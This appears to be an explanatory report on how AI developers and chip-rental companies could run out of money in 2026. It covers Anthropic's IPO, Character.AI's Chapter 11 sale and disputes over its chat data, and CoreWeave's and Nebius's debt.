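Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter and lost far less. Its revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The gap between the two companies' revenues is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all of cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Dina also reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was -109%, a difference much too large for this accounting choice to explain.

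Anthropic's $567 million operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic then raised much more in its initial public offering. On November 18 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, a price that was above its announced range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). The sale brought in about $81 billion. Nearly all of that should go to Anthropic rather than its existing shareholders, because the company itself was selling 97% of the shares, according to its *Amendment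 No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before.

Together these sums come to about $225 billion. If Anthropic lost half its revenue and cut none of its costs, which were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter and could keep operating for six years. That estimate is too high, because the $895 billion of commitments will raise its compute bill as new data centers open. But it suggests that a bankruptcy within Fink's five years would require a collapse in demand, probably one that lasted until the new contracts started.

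### xAI and the value of a parent company

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI no longer has to raise money from investors on its own. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

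SpaceX can also earn money from chips that xAI does not need. Anthropic, a competitor, rents the Colossus and Colossus II clusters, which were built for xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. That rent pays for part of the equipment, although the 90-day clause means it could stop in about three months. If Grok failed commercially, SpaceX could rent out more of the chips or close xAI, and neither would be a bankruptcy. SpaceX's shareholders would bear the cost, as Alphabet's shareholders do for its AI spending.

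Stability AI, a British developer known for its image generator Stable Diffusion, had no parent company. In the first quarter of 2024 it took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million. It owed nearly $100 million to cloud companies and other suppliers, which was a small sum by OpenAI's standards but more than Stability could pay. That June, a group of investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers forgave roughly $100 million of debt and released the company from $300 million in future spending commitments. A small developer can therefore run out of money over debts that a large one could easily pay, but its suppliers can also afford to forgive them.

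### What could close off new capital

Cheap open-weight models are the most persistent threat. Their makers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so any cloud company can run a copy and charge little more than the cost of computing. A developer that must recover its training costs cannot match that price for long. If Anthropic had charged 30% less in the first half of 2026 for the same usage, its operating loss would have been about $5.6 billion, eight times the actual loss.

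So far, revenue has kept growing despite the price cuts. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in a quarter when its revenue grew almost 50%. Customers evidently bought much more, but these figures don't show how much of the increase was due to lower prices and how much to better models.

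A late or disappointing model hurts its developer faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Insiders blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the summer, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's.

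Both cases show that customers switch easily, but also that a developer can recover. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic earlier in the year, then had a strong third quarter. Two flat months are limited evidence, and even if its annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, it will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. A weak release becomes dangerous when a developer will run out of money before its next release.

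The office-rental company WeWork is a well-known case of a failed share offering. It signed leases of about 15 years and rented desks to customers who could often leave after a month, much as developers now sign multi-year contracts for compute and sell it by the token. When WeWork tried to go public in 2019, it had $47 billion of lease obligations and about $4 billion of contracted revenue. Investors balked, and WeWork withdrew the offering in September, losing a $6 billion loan that depended on the sale. Its largest shareholder, SoftBank, rescued it when it was weeks from running out of cash, but it went bankrupt four years later.

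Like WeWork, OpenAI has losses about as large as its revenue, but that revenue nearly tripled in a year and the company can still draw on large sums from March. Anthropic's offering also shows that the public market was open to AI developers in November. This may help OpenAI less than it seems, because investors who want shares in an AI developer can now buy Anthropic, which loses much less money. Krudy reports that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found even Anthropic's price "too rich".

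Regulation would strain developers' finances mainly by delaying releases, because a developer that has to hold back a finished model still pays for its compute. Anthropic's own rules could have a similar effect. In its November amendment, the company warned that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, which would bring extra safeguards. The growth figures for 2026 are of little use in judging this risk. A rule that bound every developer equally might even ease the strain, because none would lose customers to a rival that had released first.

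A court judgment can exhaust a company's cash in a day. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so a jury could in theory have awarded $72 billion against a company that had just raised $13 billion. Anthropic's revenue and capital have since grown enough that it could pay even that, but a smaller developer could not. A judgment can also bankrupt a profitable company. The oil company Texaco was profitable when it filed for Chapter 11 in 1987, after a court ordered it to pay more than $10 billion and it could not post the bond it needed to appeal.

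### Why a failing developer may never reach a court

Unlike a railroad's track, a model developer's most valuable assets may lose most of their value before a bankruptcy court can auction them. Its researchers can resign at any time, and its models age within months. A buyer therefore has good reason to act as soon as the developer looks weak rather than wait for the auction. The developer's investors also prefer an early sale, since shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy and often get nothing.

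A buyer can hire a developer's staff and license its models instead of taking over the whole company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which investors had valued at $4 billion nine months earlier. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest gain. Such a deal is quicker than a takeover and less likely to face a long merger review, although Britain's competition regulator examined this one as a merger before clearing it. Under the tests for Fink's prediction, it would count at most as a loose pass.

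Suppliers have their own reasons to keep a model developer out of bankruptcy court. Amazon and Google sell compute to Anthropic and also own part of it. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mostly on its Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. If Anthropic were in financial trouble, Amazon could lose both its investment and a very large customer by insisting on payment, so it would probably accept smaller or later payments before going to court.

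These alternatives to bankruptcy become harder to use as the company gets bigger. Few buyers could afford OpenAI at anything near $1.25 trillion, and competition authorities would probably oppose a purchase by those that could. A buyer might want the researchers and models without the compute contracts, which would leave the original company owing hundreds of billions of dollars. The suppliers could agree to cancel those contracts, as Stability's did, but some have borrowed heavily in the expectation of being paid. Chapter 11 lets a company drop contracts without the other side's consent, so the more a developer has promised to buy, the more attractive a filing becomes.

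A rescue can also be temporary. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in 2024, but Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

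## What happens when an AI company goes bankrupt: Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, many of them designed by other users. Former Google researchers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. That valuation is large enough for the loose test of Fink's prediction but not the strict one. In the 2024 deal, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, much of it to buy out those investors. The company that remained filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026.

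### Why it was short of money

Colin Adams, the chief executive, described the company's finances in a declaration to the court. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays a report by the technology news site 404 Media on the declaration. The 2026 costs are monthly averages, calculated from January to August totals of $56.1 million for compute and $19.7 million for staff.

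| Character.AI | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Compute, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Staff, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Revenue from the company's best month would not have covered an average month of compute in any of the three years. If every month of 2025 had matched that record, the company would have taken in about $64 million and spent $120 million on compute alone.

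In 2026 compute and staff cost about $9.5 million a month. Even with record monthly revenue and no other expenses, Character.AI would have lost $4.2 million a month. In August it was losing about twice that, so its revenue must have been well below the record, or it had other large costs such as lawyers, or both.

The company had already made the obvious cuts by moving its models to cheaper GPUs, reducing its staff, and switching from developing its own foundation models to further training open-weight ones. Its compute bill fell by half in two years. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

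Too few users paid. A subscription costs about $10 a month, so the best month's subscription revenue came from roughly 280,000 people. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told the court its platform hosts "tens of millions of users". The 163 million includes past users. If 20 million people were using the app, about 1.4% of them subscribed, and revenue from all sources was at most 27 cents per user per month, while compute in 2026 cost 35 cents.

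Heavy users are also a financial problem for a companion app. Someone who chats with a character for three hours a day uses far more compute than someone who chats once a week, but pays the same subscription or nothing. Advertising brings in somewhat more from heavy users, but evidently not enough to cover the cost of the extra compute.

### How much the lawsuits mattered

Adams attributed the company's problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania's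 Department of State and State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May.

These cases cannot explain most of the losses. The $4.2 million calculated above excludes all legal costs, and insurers reimbursed the company for some of its settlements. Koebler (2026) writes in the 404 Media report *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

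Character.AI also lost some users because of pressure over child safety. In 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Minors hold about a tenth of its US accounts, but if the average user cost more in compute than the company earned from them, losing these users may have reduced its losses.

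The lawsuits probably did more damage by putting off investors. Character.AI was losing about $100 million a year, which AI investors have often been willing to cover for an app with tens of millions of users. But anyone who bought the whole company would have taken on an unknown number of injury claims. Unlike an ordinary merger, a sale through bankruptcy court can transfer a business without those claims. The lawsuits therefore help explain why the company filed for bankruptcy instead of finding another rescuer, though it would have run out of money even without them.

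### From the petition to the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy while it still had $59.4 million in the bank, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. That would have covered about seven months of losses at its August rate. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Bankruptcy petitions give debts only in broad ranges, so the true figure could be nearer $100 million. Character.AI could still pay its bills, but waiting would have used up the money that kept the app running, and once an app shuts down, it quickly loses its users and most of its value.

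By then most of Character.AI's staff had left. In September 2025, Disney had demanded that the company stop using its characters. A year later, Disney hired the company's former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, according to *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026). Of the 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney by the day after the filing. Eighteen remained on the payroll, six of them on the safety team, and the company expected only eight to stay until the end of the case.

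The petition triggers the automatic stay, which halts debt collection and most lawsuits and seizures of property. Character.AI asked the court to restate the stay for creditors worldwide. It also wanted to remind its suppliers that they could not end a contract merely because it had filed for bankruptcy. One exception to the stay lets states keep enforcing laws that protect the public, though they generally cannot collect money while the case continues.

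Suppliers with unpaid bills normally have to wait along with other creditors. But a company can ask to pay some suppliers early if it cannot operate without them, and Character.AI asked to pay up to $2.5 million to the vendors that host its platform and store its data. It said it could not replace them and could lose the data if it lost them. It also asked to drop its agreement with WeWork for a New York office. The other party to a dropped contract can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever money is left for ordinary creditors.

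Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company can sell its assets before its creditors have agreed how to divide the money. A stalking horse bidder makes the opening offer, which sets the minimum price for the auction, and may receive a fee if someone else wins. Disney was the stalking horse bidder, offering $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology. The license is perpetual but not exclusive, so the company could still sell the app and the models to another buyer.

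On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the rest. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs would get $350,000 if another bidder won. A rival would have had to offer more than $10.35 million in cash to leave the creditors better off.

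Smirks and Pangs had to raise its offer substantially to win the auction. Character.AI values the winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's bid for the license stayed at $20 million. Character.AI had asked the court to keep the financial backer behind Smirks and Pangs confidential, but *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

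If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. In the bankruptcy of Caduceus Medical Group, the backup bidder completed the purchase after the stalking-horse bidder pulled out over a lease, according to ElevenFlo, a site that tracks bankruptcies.

In early December, both sales still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete them around December 31. The app may survive, but Character Technologies has said it will probably stop operating afterward, so it is likely to become a shell company that pays out its remaining money.

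### Who gets paid, and what shareholders receive

The two winning bids total about $52 million, roughly 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. Disney's license costs less than 1% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024 to get a license and hire the founders.

The money goes to creditors in a fixed order. A lender with collateral is paid first, from the sale of that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' and bankers' fees and the company's bills since filing, followed by certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and people who have won lawsuits against the company, share what remains in proportion to what they are owed before shareholders receive anything.

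Character.AI's creditors may do fairly well. If the company kept losing $8.5 million a month, it would end the year with about $37 million of its original cash. The two sales would bring that to about $82 million. This estimate is rough because the departures should have cut the company's losses, while legal fees from the bankruptcy added to them. Disney may also have paid some of its $20 million before the filing, since it signed a prepayment agreement with the company in September, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

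If $75 million is left after the costs of the case and the remaining debts are $60 million, creditors are paid in full and shareholders divide $15 million. If successful injury claims raise the debts to $150 million, unsecured creditors get 50 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing. The lawsuits affect this division more than they affected the monthly losses, because each dollar awarded to a plaintiff leaves less for other creditors or shareholders.

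Shareholders sometimes recover part of their money. When the financial software company Creativemass liquidated in 2025, its unsecured creditors received everything they were owed and shareholders expected about 45% of their investment, according to ElevenFlo's *Creativemass*. At Character.AI, the investors from 2023 have less at stake than the fall in value suggests, because most of them had already been bought out with Google's money. Employees and others who held shares afterward are more exposed to losses.

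### What the buyer of a model gets

A model's weights are a file that can be copied, so Character.AI can license its technology to Disney and still sell the same models to Smirks and Pangs. Each extra license brings in money for creditors but makes the models less valuable to the main buyer, who will have to share them with a possible competitor.

Character.AI's newer models are probably worth little by themselves because they began as free open-weight models. A buyer would be paying for the additional training, the brand and the users, and could replace the underlying model with a better one within months. A developer that had trained a leading model from scratch would have something scarcer to sell, at least for a few months.

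The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes AI companies as both using models, data or software under license and granting licenses to partners and customers. A bankrupt company generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright license without the owner's consent, so a buyer could acquire a product without the right to use part of it. Most open-weight licenses are permissive enough to avoid this problem, but a private agreement with another developer might not be.

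The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, since a training process produces them rather than a human author. Companies mostly protect them as trade secrets, which requires keeping them secret, and that is harder to guarantee after three quarters of the staff have left for one company. Disney needed the license to use the technology lawfully, but it didn't have to pay the creditors to hire the people who understood it.

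### Conversations as an asset

Character.AI holds chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the state attorneys general, the sale would also include IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. Some users discussed eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

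The law firm Jenner & Block (2025) points out that customer data is often one of a bankrupt company's most valuable assets, but that mishandling it can destroy trust and lower the sale price. It gives the example of the electronics chain RadioShack, which tried to sell records on more than 100 million customers in 2015. After dozens of states objected, the buyer received only a small part of the data. Those records were mostly names, addresses and purchases, which are much less sensitive than a teenager's conversations with a chatbot presented as a therapist.

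Character.AI's chats are also harder to separate from the business. A user who has talked to the same character for a year will probably leave if the character forgets everything, so a buyer that wants to run the app needs the chat histories. The company makes roughly this argument when it denies selling data to "a data buyer". But a buyer could also use the histories to train models or target advertising, and the original contract did not rule that out.

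On October 14, the states began pressing for any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy. A template contract filed three weeks later contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators, but these expire when the sale closes. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract also calls for a court order that lets the chats move without users' further consent and places no duties on the buyer beyond those it has accepted.

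On November 24 the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. They argued that state law forbids the sale of users' personal information in this case, especially since the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell such information. At a minimum, they wanted children's conversations and other sensitive information excluded from the sale. They also said the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards that state consumer protection and chatbot laws require.

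The states have since won part of what they asked for. The company said after the auction that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. That may not cover chats that people wrote as minors but that now belong to adult accounts, which the states had mentioned. It also would not cover children who gave a false age. The judge could still require more, but strict conditions might lead the buyer to withdraw or pay less, at the creditors' expense.

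### People with claims over harm

A bankruptcy changes where people suing over injuries can pursue their claims and how much they can collect. The stay halts their lawsuits against the company. If they win later, they rank alongside its unpaid suppliers. They may still be able to collect from insurers or other defendants, such as Google, which some families also sued.

They probably cannot hold the new owner liable. Smirks and Pangs wants the court to find that it is not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. A buyer would pay much less for the app without this protection, so creditors as a group benefit from it. But someone whose injury comes to light in 2028 could find that the old company has no money left and the new owner owes them nothing.

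That protection may be weaker than it looks. Character.AI does not regard its 163 million current and past users as creditors, and chose to inform them through its blog and app because contacting them all, even by email, would cost too much. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new General Motors over old ignition switch defects, because the bankrupt company had known about the defects and not properly notified the owners. The ruling does not bind a Delaware court, and Character.AI's users may have weaker cases. But an injured former user who never saw the blog post could make a similar argument.

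### Do the economics of AI work?

Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. He argues that many AI companies face the same kinds of costs as those in Character.AI's filing. OpenAI and Anthropic have survived, he says, because they keep raising money, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue.

He is right that access to money made a large difference. Even if Character.AI's August revenue matched its monthly record, the company lost at least $1.50 that month for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was just as large relative to its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but OpenAI could still raise more money. Investors had reasons beyond OpenAI's size to favor it. Its revenue was growing fast, while Character.AI's subscription revenue had at times fallen below $1 million a month and many of its employees had left because they doubted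 it would survive.

The filing is poor evidence about AI businesses in general. Even at its record revenue, Character.AI would have spent $1.32 on compute for each dollar it took in during 2026. Most of that presumably went to serving users, since the company no longer built its own foundation models. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, most of whom pay by usage. Both companies rent the same kind of chips, so the difference must come mainly from how much customers pay for the work those chips do.

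Koebler's claim would hold up better if it were only that long, free conversations are hard to make money from. Character.AI halved its compute bill, used free models and added advertising, but still could not cover its costs. Other chatbots with many free users face a similar problem, although most do not have Character.AI's young audience or its lawsuits, both of which probably made the app less attractive to advertisers.

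A larger developer's bankruptcy would also involve different creditors. Character.AI was able to cut its compute spending quickly, so evidently little of that spending was committed under long-term contracts. If a larger developer dropped a $100 billion compute contract in Chapter 11 and the supplier could rent the capacity to others for only $70 billion, the supplier would claim the remaining $30 billion. That claim alone could be far larger than everything owed to employees, customers and people suing over harm.

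Time would also be a more serious problem for a developer that sells its models to businesses. Character.AI planned to complete its sale about eleven weeks after the petition, and its users had a reason to wait because their characters and chat histories existed nowhere else. A business that uses a developer's models can often switch to a rival's in days, and would have good reason to do so once it heard about the filing.

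## How companies that rent out AI chips can run out of money

When Character.AI cut its compute bill, its suppliers lost revenue. A neocloud in that position still has to repay the loans on its chips.

### From a signed customer to a repaid loan

In a typical deal, a customer such as Microsoft or OpenAI agrees to rent a certain number of chips for several years. The neocloud takes the contract to lenders and borrows most of the price of the chips. It usually sets up a separate legal entity to own the chips, hold the contract and owe the loan, so that the lenders can collect the rent and seize the chips if the entity misses a payment. The neocloud then buys the chips, nearly always from Nvidia, and installs them in a data center that it has leased or built. The rent first covers power, staff and the building, and then repays the loan. After the last repayment, the neocloud keeps whatever the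 old chips still earn.

In July 2026, for example, Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $775 million against chips already running and the payments customers had promised for them. The loan is due in 2030 and carries an interest rate 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar loans, according to Stanciuc's *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (2026).

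The interest rate a neocloud pays depends heavily on who its customers are. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, paid 2.25 points above SOFR in March for a loan with an investment-grade rating. In August, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), it paid 5.50 points above SOFR for a loan that relied on customers with junk ratings or none. The difference adds $32.5 million a year in interest on each $1 billion borrowed.

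Neoclouds depend heavily on a few customers. Much of CoreWeave's backlog (the revenue it expects from signed contracts) comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). Microsoft and Meta are building their own data centers and may need CoreWeave less when those open.

Neoclouds often lease buildings for longer than their customers' contracts last. Jeffrey Moerdler, who heads the data center practice at a law firm, called neoclouds "WeWork 2.0" in Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026) because they sign 15-year leases while their customers sign for three years at most. That describes the smaller neoclouds better than CoreWeave or Nscale, whose largest customers have signed for longer. But even a five-year contract covers only a third of a 15-year lease. To fill the building for the remaining ten years,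 the neocloud will have to find new customers and probably buy new chips.

Some neoclouds also build before they have a customer. CoreWeave warns in its filings, excerpted in *Primary documents*, that it expects to commit substantial resources to new sites "in advance of securing customer contracts". Construction can run late too. CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data center. Customers generally don't pay until the chips are running, and the chips lose value in the meantime.

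### When rent falls before the loan is repaid

Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $25 million of its own money and a $75 million loan. It repays the loan over five years at 10% interest, in equal installments that total about $19.8 million a year. A customer signs a two-year contract that brings the neocloud $30 million a year after running costs. Market prices fall by 25% a year, so the chips bring in $16.9 million in the year after the contract ends, and less each year after that. If the customer instead signed for five years at a discount, the contract would bring in $25 million a year.

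| Millions of dollars | Loan repayment | Rent with a two-year contract | Rent with a five-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Year 2 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Year 3 | 19.8 | 16.9 | 25.0 |
| Year 4 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 25.0 |
| Year 5 | 19.8 | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| Total | 98.9 | 99.0 | 125.0 |

With the two-year contract, the rent falls $2.9 million short of the loan repayment in year three, and the shortfall grows to $10.3 million by year five. The company had $20.4 million left over from the first two years. If it saved all of that, it would have just enough to repay the loan, but would be left with only some old chips in return for its own $25 million. But a growing neocloud uses its spare cash as the down payment on the next batch of chips. If it has done that and nobody will lend it more, it defaults in year three.

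Refinancing would only postpone the problem. The company still owes $49.2 million after two years. A new five-year loan at 10% would reduce its yearly repayments to $13.0 million, which the rent would cover in year three but not in year four. At 15%, roughly the rate investors demanded from CoreWeave in October, the repayments would be $14.7 million.

The example also overstates what the company has left, because it assumes that running costs fall along with rent. Power and the building cost about the same whatever the chips earn. If the $30 million is $40 million of rent minus $10 million of fixed costs, a fall in rent to $22.5 million leaves only $12.5 million in year three.

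The five-year contract covers every repayment with $5.2 million to spare, and over five years the company gets its own money back. But by year three, the customer is paying $25 million for chips it could rent elsewhere for $16.9 million. Even a customer that can afford this may try to renegotiate, and a weaker one may be unable to pay. The long contract protects the neocloud against falling prices only if the customer stays solvent. Feeley argues that a neocloud's revenue, collateral and customers would all deteriorate in the same slump, which is why lenders want to see income that doesn't depend on AI.

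### How quickly chips lose value

The rental price of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, fell faster than the 25% per year in the example. On the spot market, where customers rent at short notice, it fell by about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025, according to an index by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Feeley cites. At that rate, about a third per year, the neocloud in the example would collect $12.9 million in rent in year three.

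The H100's price probably fell unusually far because the chip was very scarce in 2023. The figure is also more than a year old, and Oracle has recently rented out old GPUs at higher prices, which suggests that prices have since risen for at least some chips. Feeley wrote in late October that he saw no sustained recovery in H100 prices. Both could be true, because some of Oracle's deals were renewals, and existing customers may pay more to avoid moving.

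Companies must also choose how many years to spread the cost of chips over in their accounts. CoreWeave uses six. Nebius used four until January 2026, when it switched to five. On $100 million of chips, the yearly charge is $16.7 million over six years and $33.3 million over three. In the example's first year, when rental income is $30 million and interest is $7.5 million, the company would have the same amount of cash either way, but it would report a profit of $5.8 million using six years and a loss of $10.8 million using three.

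The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were writing off their chips over too many years. Nvidia brings out new chips every year or so, and he thought two or three years was more realistic. He estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips last that long, and that customers were still using its 2020 chips heavily. Amazon had already shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

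Oracle's renewals support Nvidia's position on how long chips last, but a chip can work for six years and still earn most of its money in the first two. In the example with the two-year contract, the chips would bring in $106 million over six years, 57% of it in the first two. If accountants spread the cost of the chips evenly over six years, they would charge only a third of that cost in the first two, so the company's profits would look best just before its rental income fell. A lender avoids this problem if the borrower repays the loan faster than the chips lose value.

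Feeley's illustration leaves out loan repayments. He imagines a $1 billion cluster with a $700 million loan, and calculates that the chips might be worth $430 million after two years. He compares this with the full $700 million, which gives a gap of $270 million. If the borrower repaid in equal installments, as in the example, it would owe $459 million by then, and the gap would be about $29 million. His argument is stronger for bonds, because the borrower usually repays the whole amount at the end.

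### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

CoreWeave expanded from three data centers to 51 in four years, largely with borrowed money. In June 2026 it sold bonds that yielded 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By mid-October, the bonds' price had fallen so far that new buyers could earn about 15%. For a bond with six years left, that is a drop of about a fifth.

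On October 13 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of the bonds' yield on X, and Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%. Deutscher reports that Oracle's shares fell 8.8% and that those of three smaller companies, DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, each fell more than 10%. Shares in Dell, which sells servers to neoclouds, fell 11.3%.

Investors were already nervous before the chart spread alarm. Several AI companies had recently delayed their share listings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator that Nvidia backs. On the morning of October 14, high inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, which made all borrowing more expensive. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, said investors were worried about debt that companies would have to refinance "at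 punishingly high rates", according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026).

By October 15, one CoreWeave bond yielded more than 16%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Five-year insurance on the company's debt cost about 1,000 basis points a year, which implied an almost 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. As with Oracle, this estimate is probably too high, but even half that chance would be a substantial risk for a company far above the strict test's $10 billion minimum.

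Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told his staff that the market was acting irrationally and that the backlog "more than supports" the company's debts. The third-quarter results, published on November 10, give him some support. Revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and the backlog grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). But CoreWeave's interest expense was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million, and it had a net loss of $709 million.

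CoreWeave could still pay that interest, because its operating income is calculated after subtracting a large charge for the declining value of its chips, which uses no cash. Expansion is the greater strain. The company plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $7.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

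Higher yields make new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave but do not raise the interest on bonds it has already sold. If it had to refinance all $46.9 billion of its debt at 15%, interest would be $7.0 billion a year, nearly half of its annual revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said that at current yields the company did not intend to sell any more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027.

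Instead, CoreWeave planned a loan secured on customer contracts, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds pay. The loan is cheaper because its lenders would be paid first from those contracts. That also makes the existing bonds riskier, since less would be left for bondholders if the company failed.

Nebius signed a $3.5 billion bridge loan with Citibank on October 17, according to *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026). A bridge loan is a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with a longer one. Nebius had to pay far less than 15%, but the loan was much shorter than the one it had taken in July.

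| Nebius loans | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $775 million | $3.5 billion |
| Due | 2030 | October 16, 2027 |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.50 points | 2.75 points, rising in steps to 3.50 |
| Security | Running chips and the payments customers owe for them | Substantially all of the borrowers' assets |

The interest margin rises every 90 days to encourage Nebius to replace the loan early, but the highest margin would cost only about $26 million a year more than the lowest on the full amount. The due date is a much greater danger. Nebius had not announced a replacement by mid-November, though it listed customer prepayments, new debt and selling shares among its options. It must also keep a minimum amount of cash, so it could breach the loan's terms before October 2027 even without missing a payment.

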